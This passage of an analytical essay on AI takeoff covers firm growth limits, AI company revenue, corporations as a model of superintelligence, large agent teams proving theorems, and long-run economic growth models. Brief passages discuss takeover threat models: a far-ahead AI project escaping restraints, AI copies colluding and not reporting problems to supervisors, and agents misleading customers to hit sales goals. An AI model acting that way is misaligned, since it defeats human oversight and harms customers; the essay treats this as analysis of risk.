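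Even a lasting advantage may not attract enough money for very fast growth. Yudkowsky's example was the investor Warren Buffett, who had earned higher returns than the economy for so long that luck seemed an unlikely explanation. His company, Berkshire Hathaway, still grew mostly by reinvesting its own gains, although other investors could in principle have given him hundreds of billions of dollars.

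A firm with a successful product eventually runs out of new customers. If it sells to 1% of its possible customers, it can double its customer base six times, to 64%, but not seven. To double its revenue again, it needs higher prices, more sales per customer or a new product.

Governments can also break up a company that dominates its market. The United States sued Standard Oil in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split it into 34 companies. Five years was fast enough to deal with an oil company, but a company that doubled in size every four months would double fifteen times in that period.

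### The AI companies

The leading AI companies are the closest thing yet to UberTool. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

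Claude also does some of the thinking that Engelbart's tools left to people, so Yudkowsky's first explanation of Engelbart's failure applies less to Anthropic, but the second still applies. Unlike UberTool, Anthropic sells its main product. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three companies also compete with Anthropic. Anthropic relies on other companies for its computers too. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) lists commitments of at least $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $161 billion for leased equipment connected with the chip company Broadcom.

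Anthropic's sales have grown far faster than those of almost any firm in the studies above. Its revenue was about $0.4 billion in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. For a finer comparison, the table uses annualized revenue, which scales up a short period's sales to a full year. The figures for Anthropic come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* and an estimate by the data firm Sacra. For OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the figures up to 2025 come from its finance chief, Sarah Friar, in January 2026, and the later ones from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The doubling times are calculated from these figures.

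| Company and period | Annualized revenue at start | Annualized revenue at end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–December 2024 | $0.087 billion | $1 billion | 3.1 months |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $1 billion | $9 billion | 3.8 months |
| Anthropic, January–May 2026 | $9 billion | $47 billion | 2.1 months |
| Anthropic, June–October 2026 | $47 billion | $80 billion | 6.5 months |
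| OpenAI, 2024 | $2 billion | $6 billion | 7.6 months |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $6 billion | over $20 billion | about 7 months |
| OpenAI, January–September 2026 | over $20 billion | $50 billion | about 7 months |
| OpenAI, October–November 2026 | $50 billion | $50 billion | no growth |

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose about 920-fold, or nearly ten doublings, in less than three years. That is much faster than doubling every nine months, the rate that would take a project from 0.01% of the world's capacity to half of it in ten years. But Anthropic started from almost nothing, and its growth then slowed. Even at $80 billion, its annualized revenue was less than 0.1% of world output.

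Ordinary limits on firms explain much of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts cut about $600 million from Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. The company also had to rent computers on short contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and it went from an operating profit back to a loss. Mowshowitz adds that customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and that OpenAI had released an impressive competitor. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

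The same happened to OpenAI soon afterward. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Then its next model disappointed customers, and Forlini reports that annualized revenue at the end of November was about 20% below the company's expectations. Meanwhile, Google's newest model was gaining market share.

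### Revenue, market value and capacity

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not fully comparable. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, the AI company can record either the full $100 or the $80 it receives. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic appears to record the full amount for some cloud sales, while OpenAI records only its share for certain sales. Annualized figures are even less exact. OpenAI's combines subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use its products, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). In October, OpenAI reported a figure $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

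Market value is even less stable. In May 2026, private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. On November 17, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised at most $64 billion. Within days the sale had raised $81 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. By December 4, the shares were trading 45% above the offer price. Anthropic can't have become 45% more productive in less than three weeks. The share price depends on what investors expect the company to earn over many years, so it can rise suddenly when those expectations change.

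A rising market value can make a company's accounts look worse. Anthropic recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, though its operating loss was only $0.7 billion. Of the net loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors could convert into its shares had become more valuable.

A takeoff depends more directly on productive capacity, meaning the computers, people and knowledge a company can use. Anthropic's spending roughly tripled in 2025, while its revenue rose twelvefold. Most of the revenue growth must therefore have come from earning more per dollar spent, perhaps because its models were better or its computers busier, so revenue growth would overstate any growth in capacity. Spending is also a poor measure of capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, operating expenses rose by 65% and revenue by only 47%, but some of the extra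 money went to more expensive computing and a program that matches employees' charitable donations.

Computing power is a more direct measure. Friar put OpenAI's computing power at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, so it doubled about every seven months, almost exactly as fast as revenue. This fits a statement in Anthropic's prospectus that demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute". But computing power and revenue would also rise together if OpenAI built data centers because it expected more sales.

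Extrapolating any of these curves is risky, as Anthropic's quarterly revenue shows. Its doubling time fell from about five months in late 2025 to 2.5 months in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.3 in the second, which looks like the start of singular growth. Even if the doubling time had then stayed at 2.3 months, revenue would have exceeded the output of the world economy, roughly $30 trillion a quarter, before the end of 2028. But the doubling time rose to 5.4 months in the third quarter, which would postpone that date to 2031. Annualized revenue from July to October doubled only about every ten months, which would postpone it to 2035. A few months of new sales figures moved the projected date by about seven years, and those figures depended partly on discounts, rivals' products and the price of rented computers.

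## Are corporations a good model of superintelligence?

A company can design an airliner far better than any single engineer could. Some people conclude that corporations are already superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person. They look to the history of corporations for hints about AI, but they draw very different lessons from it.

Optimists point out that people have become much richer even though corporations pursue profit, which isn't the same as the good of humanity, and that governments have restrained the worst companies. They expect people to manage superintelligent AI in much the same way. Critics of big business accept the comparison but think corporations are the real danger, because they make money at other people's expense and nobody fully controls them. A separate argument is that companies have long used their gains to become more capable and none has grown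 explosively, so a self-improving AI might not either.

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, compares the two one ability at a time instead of asking whether corporations count as superintelligences. It also argues that calling corporations "the real danger" changes the subject unless one has first shown that superintelligent AI is harmless or unlikely. This objection is fair, because the harm corporations do doesn't make AI any safer. Corporations also build the most capable AI systems, so the two dangers could easily arrive together.

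### What groups do well and badly

Airliner design suits a corporation because engineers can work separately on the wings, engines and electronics, as long as they agree on how the parts will fit together. Go does not divide up like this. An example on Arbital is a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010, before computers mastered the game. The company could let its best player choose the moves, but it would then play only about as well as that person and would lose to the world champion. Something similar happened in chess in 1999, when Garry Kasparov beat a huge online team whose members voted on each move.

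A simple model helps explain why adding people helps so little here. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas about a problem averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, so about one idea in six scores above 110. A group collects one idea from each member and uses the best. The table gives the average score of that best idea for people who think independently and for people whose ideas have a correlation of 0.75, perhaps because they all had the same training.

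| People in the group | Best idea, independent thinkers | Best idea, similar thinkers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 115.4 | 107.7 |
| 100 | 125.1 | 112.5 |
| 1,000 | 132.4 | 116.2 |
| 10,000 | 138.5 | 119.3 |

Going from one person to a hundred adds 25 points, but the next 9,900 people add only about 13. A single thinker whose ordinary ideas scored 140 would usually do better than any of these groups. The model also overstates how well groups do, because real groups don't always recognize their best idea. When AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators thought one of its strongest moves was a mistake, so a committee of good players would probably have rejected it.

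Arbital's article treats corporate strategy as more like Go than like airliner design. Companies often make worse strategic decisions than their smartest employee would, and sometimes worse than their chief executive would. A company's share price may fall as soon as it announces a foolish plan, which suggests that investors judged the plan better than the managers did. Few companies let their staff bet on the outcomes of projects, perhaps because the forecasts would embarrass overconfident managers. These are impressions, not measurements, and outsiders tend to remember the times they were right and the company was wrong. But these impressions fit the model, since a strategy is hard to divide into parts and to judge in advance.

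### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system in many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

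Corporations most resemble the collective form of superintelligence, according to AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety. A single company can engineer a whole smartphone or run thousands of coffee shops at once. But Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any human group so far, so even the largest corporation doesn't qualify.

Corporations are nowhere near speed superintelligence. No number of people could write an operating system in a minute, or play great chess at one second a move. Hiring more people lets a company finish more work in a year, but it doesn't help the company respond faster to a surprise, and often slows it down because each decision has to go through more people. This slowness helps governments control companies, as it did with Standard Oil.

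A fast AI would leave others less time to respond. In one of Arbital's examples, the leading AI project is two months ahead of its nearest rival. If the leader's AI thinks a hundred times as fast as a person, it can do almost 17 years' worth of human thinking in those two months. That would not amount to 17 years of ordinary research, because chip factories and laboratory experiments would run no faster. But the lead would still be much larger than a two-month lead between human teams.

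Corporations also lack quality superintelligence. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, as Einstein did. One reader replied that ordinary minds, if organized cleverly enough, might reproduce the thinking of a greater one. This is possible in principle, since a brain is itself an organization of neurons, none of which understands anything.

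Companies are limited by how slowly people exchange information. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits a second. At that rate, a person would need 37 hours to take in one megabyte, roughly the text of a long novel. Computers can send each other a megabyte in a fraction of a second. An organization of AI systems could therefore work in ways that no organization of people can, so companies' failure to think like a single great mind is weak evidence that AI teams would fail too.

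### Does the case for AI danger prove too much?

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) takes a common argument that AI will probably cause a catastrophe and substitutes corporations for AI. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right ones. They are also far more capable than individuals and use their abilities to gain money and influence. If these premises were enough to make AI an existential threat, corporations should be one too, but hardly anyone thinks they are. Grace expected people to reply that corporations consist of humans, or aren't smart enough, or don't act coherently enough. She answered that the argument about AI must then include premises about these differences.

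Grace is right about the logic, and Arbital supplies most of the missing premises. The people who run a corporation have interests of their own. An executive who fears prosecution may give up a profit for the company. If managers had a rival's chief executive murdered, they would bear most of the legal risk and receive little of the benefit. Tobacco companies have acted ruthlessly toward the public, but their employees might have refused to help kill everyone, including themselves. Every corporation must also deal with other corporations of its size, governments and public opinion, and all the people involved think at about the same speed.

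Whether an AI would escape all of these restraints depends on the kind of takeoff. If many projects have AI systems of similar ability, each system has to deal with powerful equals, much as corporations do today, unless the systems cooperate against people. If one project gets far ahead, its AI has no equals. The optimists' lesson from corporations therefore assumes that no single project will get far ahead, so it can't be a reason to believe that assumption.

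Corporations are also an easy test of how safely people can live alongside very capable organizations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and a few governments own enough nuclear weapons to destroy most large cities. The historical comparison should include governments, whose record is much less reassuring.

Grace also argued that individual people owe most of their power to what others have discovered and built. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from other continents. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. So we should not expect an AI that is somewhat smarter than one person to outdo a whole society. An AI that might take over the world should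 be compared with large organizations, or with all of them together.

She noted an exception, though, for tasks in which the best single mind matters more than the number of minds, such as Go. Suppose the best people can solve mathematical problems of difficulty nine, and nobody can solve a ten. Humanity as a whole can't solve a ten either, so the first AI that solves one overtakes the best person and all of humanity at the same moment.

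### Companies that improve themselves

Companies improve themselves, and sometimes one improvement helps produce the next. A software company may write its own bug tracker, and each improvement to it helps the developers improve it further. A retail chain may analyze its sales records to stock its shelves better, then spend the extra profit on better analysis. Companies can also buy computers and pay for AI research. On this evidence, an intelligence explosion might already be happening at the ordinary pace of business, with no cause for alarm.

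The weak point of the comparison is that a corporation's employees stay much the same as it improves. As Arbital points out, a corporation's intelligence comes almost entirely from its employees' brains, and the corporation cannot change how those brains work. Companies that try to improve their own thinking tend to add rules and procedures, which slow them down. Better bug-tracking may let a developer work faster, but it doesn't make the developer smarter. Yudkowsky made the same criticism of Engelbart's tools.

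Defenders of the comparison can answer that a company can think with warehouses full of computers as well as with its employees' brains. This answer was weak when computers did only routine work, but it has become stronger as companies have begun to use AI to write code and run experiments. However, a company in which AI does most of the research is a case of AI self-improvement, so it can't be an independent precedent for it.

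Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky would expect explosive growth from an ordinary company, though for different reasons, so the history of companies does little to settle their dispute. That history does count against the simpler idea that any feedback loop must lead to explosive growth. AI Impacts similarly notes that technology already helps to improve technology, and that a feedback loop is alarming only if there is evidence that it runs fast.

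### Which limits on firms could AI remove?

Firms stop growing partly because managers lose track of details and employees have their own goals. AI might weaken both limits. Bostrom suggested that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid much of the waste that occurs when members of a large organization want different things. Such a group would not need bonuses to motivate its members, and it would have no office politics in the usual sense.

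The computer scientist Wei Dai developed this idea in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Large companies already have an advantage in many industries. They can spread the cost of a factory or a design over more sales, and a network becomes more useful as more people join it. In his account, companies' growth is limited because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. If all the workers were AIs that shared the chief executive's goals, most of this cost would disappear, and companies could grow much larger. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of a single AI should not run an entire economy. He thought some governments might notice this and put all their country's productive resources under one AI to outcompete other countries.

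Dai's conclusion depends on the AIs wanting what the chief executive wants. Copies might share a goal with one another but not with their owner. They would then be harder to supervise than people, because a supervisor that is another copy might not want to report the problem. Copies may also make the same mistakes. In the model of groups and ideas, a correlation of 0.75 halved the benefit of adding members, and identical programs with identical information could be more correlated than that.

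The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described other advantages of digital workers in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). A company can't copy an outstanding human engineer, but it could run a million copies of an outstanding AI engineer, each with the same skill and judgment. An AI chief executive could send copies of itself to oversee every department and then merge what they had learned. Patel still expected firms to need outside competition, because a very large firm's internal plans can drift away from what customers want, and only the market can show when this has happened.

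Exact copying could also change how organizations evolve. Yudkowsky argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that companies compete and die but do not evolve as living things do, because a new company seldom closely resembles the one it came from. Much of a company's character comes from a few leaders, and a new company cannot copy them. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters, so useful changes can build up over millions of generations. If each new company kept 80% of what made its parent successful, only 11% would remain after ten generations. A company of AI workers could copy its whole staff without loss, and an improvement in how they work together would survive in every later copy. Each copy would still have to find its own customers, computers and legal permissions.

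Brynjolfsson and Hitzig study a different limit, which the economist Friedrich Hayek described in 1945. Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A local shipper knows which trucks will travel half empty, and a shopkeeper knows what the regular customers like. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this obstacle by turning local know-how into data that a company can send to headquarters, and by increasing the amount of information that headquarters can process.

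Their model compares two ways of owning something like a chain of cafés. If the local managers own the cafés, they have more reason to learn the tastes of the neighborhood, because they keep some of the benefit even if they fall out with the chain. If headquarters owns the cafés, it can coordinate them. Let N be the number of cafés and K the number that headquarters can keep track of. Let m be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let a be the fraction of the uncoordinated value that the manager could get without headquarters. If the cafés are alike and their local knowledge can travel, central ownership produces more whenever

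m > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés with a = 0.2, if headquarters can keep track of only 50, coordination has to make a manager's effort 2.4 times as valuable for the condition to hold. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, just over 1.2 times is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may still be better when it fails. When local knowledge can't reach headquarters at all, the model always favors local ownership, which was Hayek's conclusion.

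Companies used information technology to move some decisions to headquarters before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. From 1987, Walmart linked its stores to its headquarters by satellite, and managers at headquarters decided what each store would stock. Single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007.

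These examples are consistent with the model, though large chains had other advantages too, such as lower prices from suppliers. They also suggest what can happen when a limit on firms is lifted. Retailing became more concentrated over thirty years and several large chains benefited, but nothing like a takeoff followed. Raising the maximum size of a firm gives a one-time gain unless larger firms also improve faster. If every firm can buy the same AI, they can all get this gain, as Hanson would expect. The limits would matter more for a single-project takeoff if one company kept its best AI for itself.

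Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list reasons decisions might stay local. Some situations are so rare that an AI has little data about them. Messages take time to travel, which matters when a machine has to react within milliseconds. Competition law can stop companies from merging, and people may want a human judge or pilot even if an AI would do the job better. They add that studies in 2025 often found that teams of language-model agents did no better than one strong agent, and sometimes did worse. A year later, much larger teams of agents were producing results that no person had achieved.

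### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, AI agents proved that the equations do allow this, even if the outside force on the fluid is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organized the agents. The successful group had around 10,000 agents working at once, each able to run programs and read a stored copy of the internet. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another AI model spent 17 more hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

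If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The real total was probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents to the problem during the run. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

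No company could hire and brief 10,000 mathematicians in four days. OpenAI's staff could reassign agents from other problems by giving them new instructions and the solution to a related problem about fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents had found that solution in about 50 hours. When a better-trained version of the model became available partway through, the staff switched the agents to it. An ordinary company can't give its employees better brains in the middle of a project. However, OpenAI's staff made this change, and the agents did not redesign themselves.

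The team seems to have worked more like a well-run research institute with very few meetings than like one enormous mind. Ten thousand agents can form about 50 million pairs, but they sent only 2.7 million messages. If each message went to one agent, at least 94% of the pairs never communicated. The agents also produced about 48,000 tokens (pieces of words) per message, so most of the thinking happened separately. The staff encouraged different groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful insights and share them with the others.

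Nobody has reported how the same model would have done with fewer agents, so it is hard to tell how much team size mattered. The model was significantly more capable than OpenAI's best public model at the time, and the result on frictionless fluids took only about a hundredth as many agents. But a large team can be decisive when a problem depends on one rare idea. If each agent has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding it, a hundred agents will succeed about 1% of the time and 10,000 agents about 63%.

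The agents also relied on what people had already discovered, much as Grace's argument would suggest. Quanta Magazine traces the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built fluid flows from infinitely many smooth layers that combine to produce infinite speed. Their construction needed an outside force that was not smooth enough to meet the terms of the prize, and the agents overcame this last obstacle.

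Secrecy was short-lived too. OpenAI started a competing project partly because its newest model had improved sharply, and partly because it had heard a rumor about work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The project solved the Navier–Stokes problem in less than a week. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from work the two had done with its models. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen this work, but could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

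A second project in 2026 depended even more on dividing up the work. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, but nobody had turned all of it into a form a computer could check. DAPLab (2026), a research laboratory at Columbia University, describes how Claude did this in 11 days using Prove2Me, a platform that laboratory members helped build. The work required 29,500 intermediate theorems, or more than a hundred an hour, and 13 million lines of Lean.

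Prove2Me arranges the theorems in a tree, where each one depends on those below it. People and AI agents can work on different branches at the same time. An agent that needs a theorem from another branch can use its statement without reading the proof, because Lean will check the proof when somebody supplies it. The agents therefore have little need to talk to one another and no need to trust one another. The work is divided up much as it is in airliner design, except that here the parts are certain to fit together if each one passes its test.

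### From theorems to firms

Running a company is harder to divide into parts than proving a theorem, and the results are far harder to check. With Lean, a team can tell almost at once whether a proof is correct, whichever of its 10,000 members wrote it. That solves the problem of recognizing the best idea, which held back the committee of Go players. A company that launches a product may have to wait years to learn whether it succeeded, and even then may not know whether the cause was the product, the economy or a rival's mistake.

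Mistakes also do less harm in mathematics. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always keep moving smoothly and others to prove that smooth flow can break down. The groups on the wrong side would waste only computing time. But a company can't both buy a competitor and leave it alone to see which works better. Unlike equations, a company's customers, rivals and regulators also react to what it does, so a strategy that would have worked last month may fail once competitors have seen it.

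The mathematicians who set the prize problem had also stated exactly what would count as a solution, though people still have to confirm that the statement checked in Lean means what mathematicians intended. A company's goals are much vaguer. A team of agents told to increase sales might do so by misleading customers or by giving discounts that lose money, and 10,000 agents could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. Software falls between the two, because tests catch many mistakes but not all of them. Large teams of coding agents have written enormous programs, but these have tended to lose coherence when nobody coordinated the agents closely enough.

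The choice of problem may make the agents' success look more general than it was. OpenAI tried its system on all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and announced a solution to one of them. It had moved agents off the others when Navier–Stokes began to look promising, so the result is not a fair measure of how often the system fails. The result also doesn't show that the system could solve any problem with a clear answer.

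A takeoff driven by self-improvement would require AI to be good at AI research, not at running an ordinary company. AI research is easier to check than business strategy but harder to check than mathematics. A team of agents can quickly find out whether a program runs faster, or whether a small model learns more from the same amount of computing, so it can try thousands of variations and keep the best. But finding out whether an improvement in a small model will carry over to a large one may take months and an expensive training run, and nobody has a reliable test of whether a new model's goals are safe. These slow experiments and difficult judgments would limit the pace of the whole project, however quickly agents finished the work that is easy to check.

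## Did past accelerations in technology and the economy involve jumps?

While people lived by foraging, the world economy may have taken more than 200,000 years to double. Farming cut that to about a thousand years, and the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. Some economists see long periods of steady growth separated by a few transitions to much faster growth. Others think growth has followed a single accelerating curve for at least 12,000 years. If the growth rate jumped during the transitions to faster growth, AI might bring another jump with little warning. If growth has followed a curve, it could still become extremely fast soon, but the rate would pass through the levels in between.

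### Hanson's three modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the last two million years as three "modes", each with a steady rate of exponential growth. Hanson fitted the modes to rough estimates of world output. For most of the period, the estimates are really of population, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Growth it added |
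|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | over 590-fold by 2000 |

In Hanson's model, the world economy grows about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. The industrial rate is a doubling every 6.3 years, which the economy has never reached. When Hanson revised the paper in 2000, the economy was doubling about every fifteen years, and he thought it was still in the middle of a long transition to the industrial rate.

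To model a transition, he combined the output of the old mode, x, with that of the new one, y:

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger *a* makes the change sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting *a* was 2.4 for farming, which competed with foraging for land and labor, and 0.094 for industry, which improved farming and drew workers from it. Hanson therefore called the transition to farming sharp and the transition to industry smooth.

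He didn't give the lengths of the transitions in years, but his formula implies them. The growth rate took about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90% of the way between the foraging rate and the farming rate. The same part of the industrial transition takes about 430 years, from around 1806 to 2234. Neither transition is a jump in the growth rate, even in this model, which emphasizes separate modes of growth. The change to farming looks abrupt only in comparison with foraging, because it took about a hundredth of the time the foraging economy took to double. There could still have been a real jump during that change, because the population estimates for the period are a thousand years or more apart and could miss it.

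Hanson then estimated that if the next growth mode sped up growth by the same factor as one of the earlier modes had, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Depending on how he counted, the transition to this mode was due in the second half of this century, in the next century, or at a date that had already passed (1976 or 1996). In his illustration, the transition begins in 2041, when growth is only 6% faster than usual (for example, 4.24% instead of 4%). Six years later, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

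This forecast depends on three ratios. One compares foraging with the growth of animal brains, and Hanson admits that brain growth is not directly comparable with world output. His preferred model also has a mixed record. When fitted only to data up to 1900, it predicted 22-fold growth in output in the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. When fitted to data up to 2000, it implied that the next doubling would take about thirteen years instead of nineteen.

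His account suggests looking for a coming transition in small, fast-growing activities, since a new growth mode should exist on a small scale, growing at its own fast rate, long before it affects total output. Around 1750, for example, the number of scientific journals was already doubling every fifteen years, while world output took about a century to double.

### Kremer and Roodman's single curve

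The economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration without separate modes. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that population grows until income falls to subsistence, so better technology means more people. He also assumed that each person is equally likely to invent something, and that everyone can eventually use the invention. Twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast. If p is population, g is each person's research productivity and α is labor's share of output, with land receiving the rest, the result is

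(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α)

The percentage growth rate is proportional to population, which is the general equation for self-improvement with r = 2. If Kremer were exactly right, the last column of this table, calculated from his figures, would have the same value in every row.

| Year | Population | Growth per year until the next estimate | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
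| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1000 | 265 million | 0.19% | 0.71% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% | 0.54% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.41% |

The fit is rough but impressive, given that population rose more than a thousandfold. The table leaves out several periods in which population stood still or fell, such as the century of the Black Death. Kremer also ran a test that didn't depend on change over time. Among societies that could not have had contact with one another, those that started with more people later had faster growth in technology and population. But there are very few such societies to compare.

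*Modeling the Human Trajectory*, by the economist David Roodman (2020), applies the idea to world output since 10,000 BC. Its model includes random shocks to growth at every moment, so a plague or an early invention can change the later path of the economy. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), estimates that the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. This makes r equal to 1.55 in the general equation, close to its value in the worked example.

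Roodman's model, projected from 2019, reaches infinite output at a median date of 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never does is 1 in 10^69. Other choices of data moved the median to as early as 2041 or as late as 2060. Roodman considers infinite output impossible and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks.

Roodman also tested whether the Industrial Revolution was just a random fluctuation around the curve. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated later output. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also high compared with the model's predictions, even when the data used to fit it included the growth just before. Since 1990, output has been low compared with the predictions. A single curve therefore underestimates the acceleration of the nineteenth century and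 overestimates recent growth.

### Are the early figures good enough?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel (2020) argued that most figures for early periods are too unreliable to support either reading. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel agreed that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well.

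Christiano, the "Paul" in the discussion under Garfinkel's post, accepted much of this. If the economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced 13,000-fold growth in the previous 10,000 years, far more than anyone thinks occurred. In that case, growth must have accelerated before industrialization. But the estimate for AD 1 is doubtful. If it is wrong and the economy only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is believable without any acceleration.

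Christiano still preferred the curve because it has fewer parameters than three separate modes. He also thought it fits growth since 1500, where the data are more reliable, far better than a sum of exponentials does. Garfinkel answered that the data since 1500 are also poor in places, and that a transition spreading unevenly around the world would not look like a neat sum of exponentials. Potatoes and corn from the Americas also raised populations elsewhere, which may have been a one-time accident.

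Garfinkel and Christiano also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel listed many differences between farming and industrial societies, including fossil fuels, education, finance, faster transport and organized research. Christiano replied that a long list makes a sudden change less likely, because many separate causes should produce gradual change unless something makes them all shift together. Garfinkel thought they did shift together within a few centuries, perhaps because some changes set off others. The economic historian Robert Allen, for example, argues that trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labor-saving machines.

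Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy. A growth rate that rises more slowly, as in Roodman's own estimate, still leads to infinity. Roodman is right about this, but when Garfinkel fitted population data up to 1700, the plausible range for the exponent was −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, meaning no acceleration. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable though ambiguous fit with acceleration. That seems fair for the whole period, but almost all of the reliable evidence comes from the last few centuries.

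The choice between the readings matters more for how much warning people would get than for how fast growth might become. Roodman pointed out that Hanson's modes also lead to a singularity if they continue. After a mode that doubles output every two weeks, the next could arrive within days and double output in seconds or minutes.

### Inside the Industrial Revolution

Britain has much better records for the crucial period. In *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (1985), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated growth well below the figures Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published in 1962.

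| Period | Output growth per year (Crafts) | Growth per head (Crafts) | Output growth per year (Deane and Cole) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| 1780–1801 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 1801–1831 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 3.1% |

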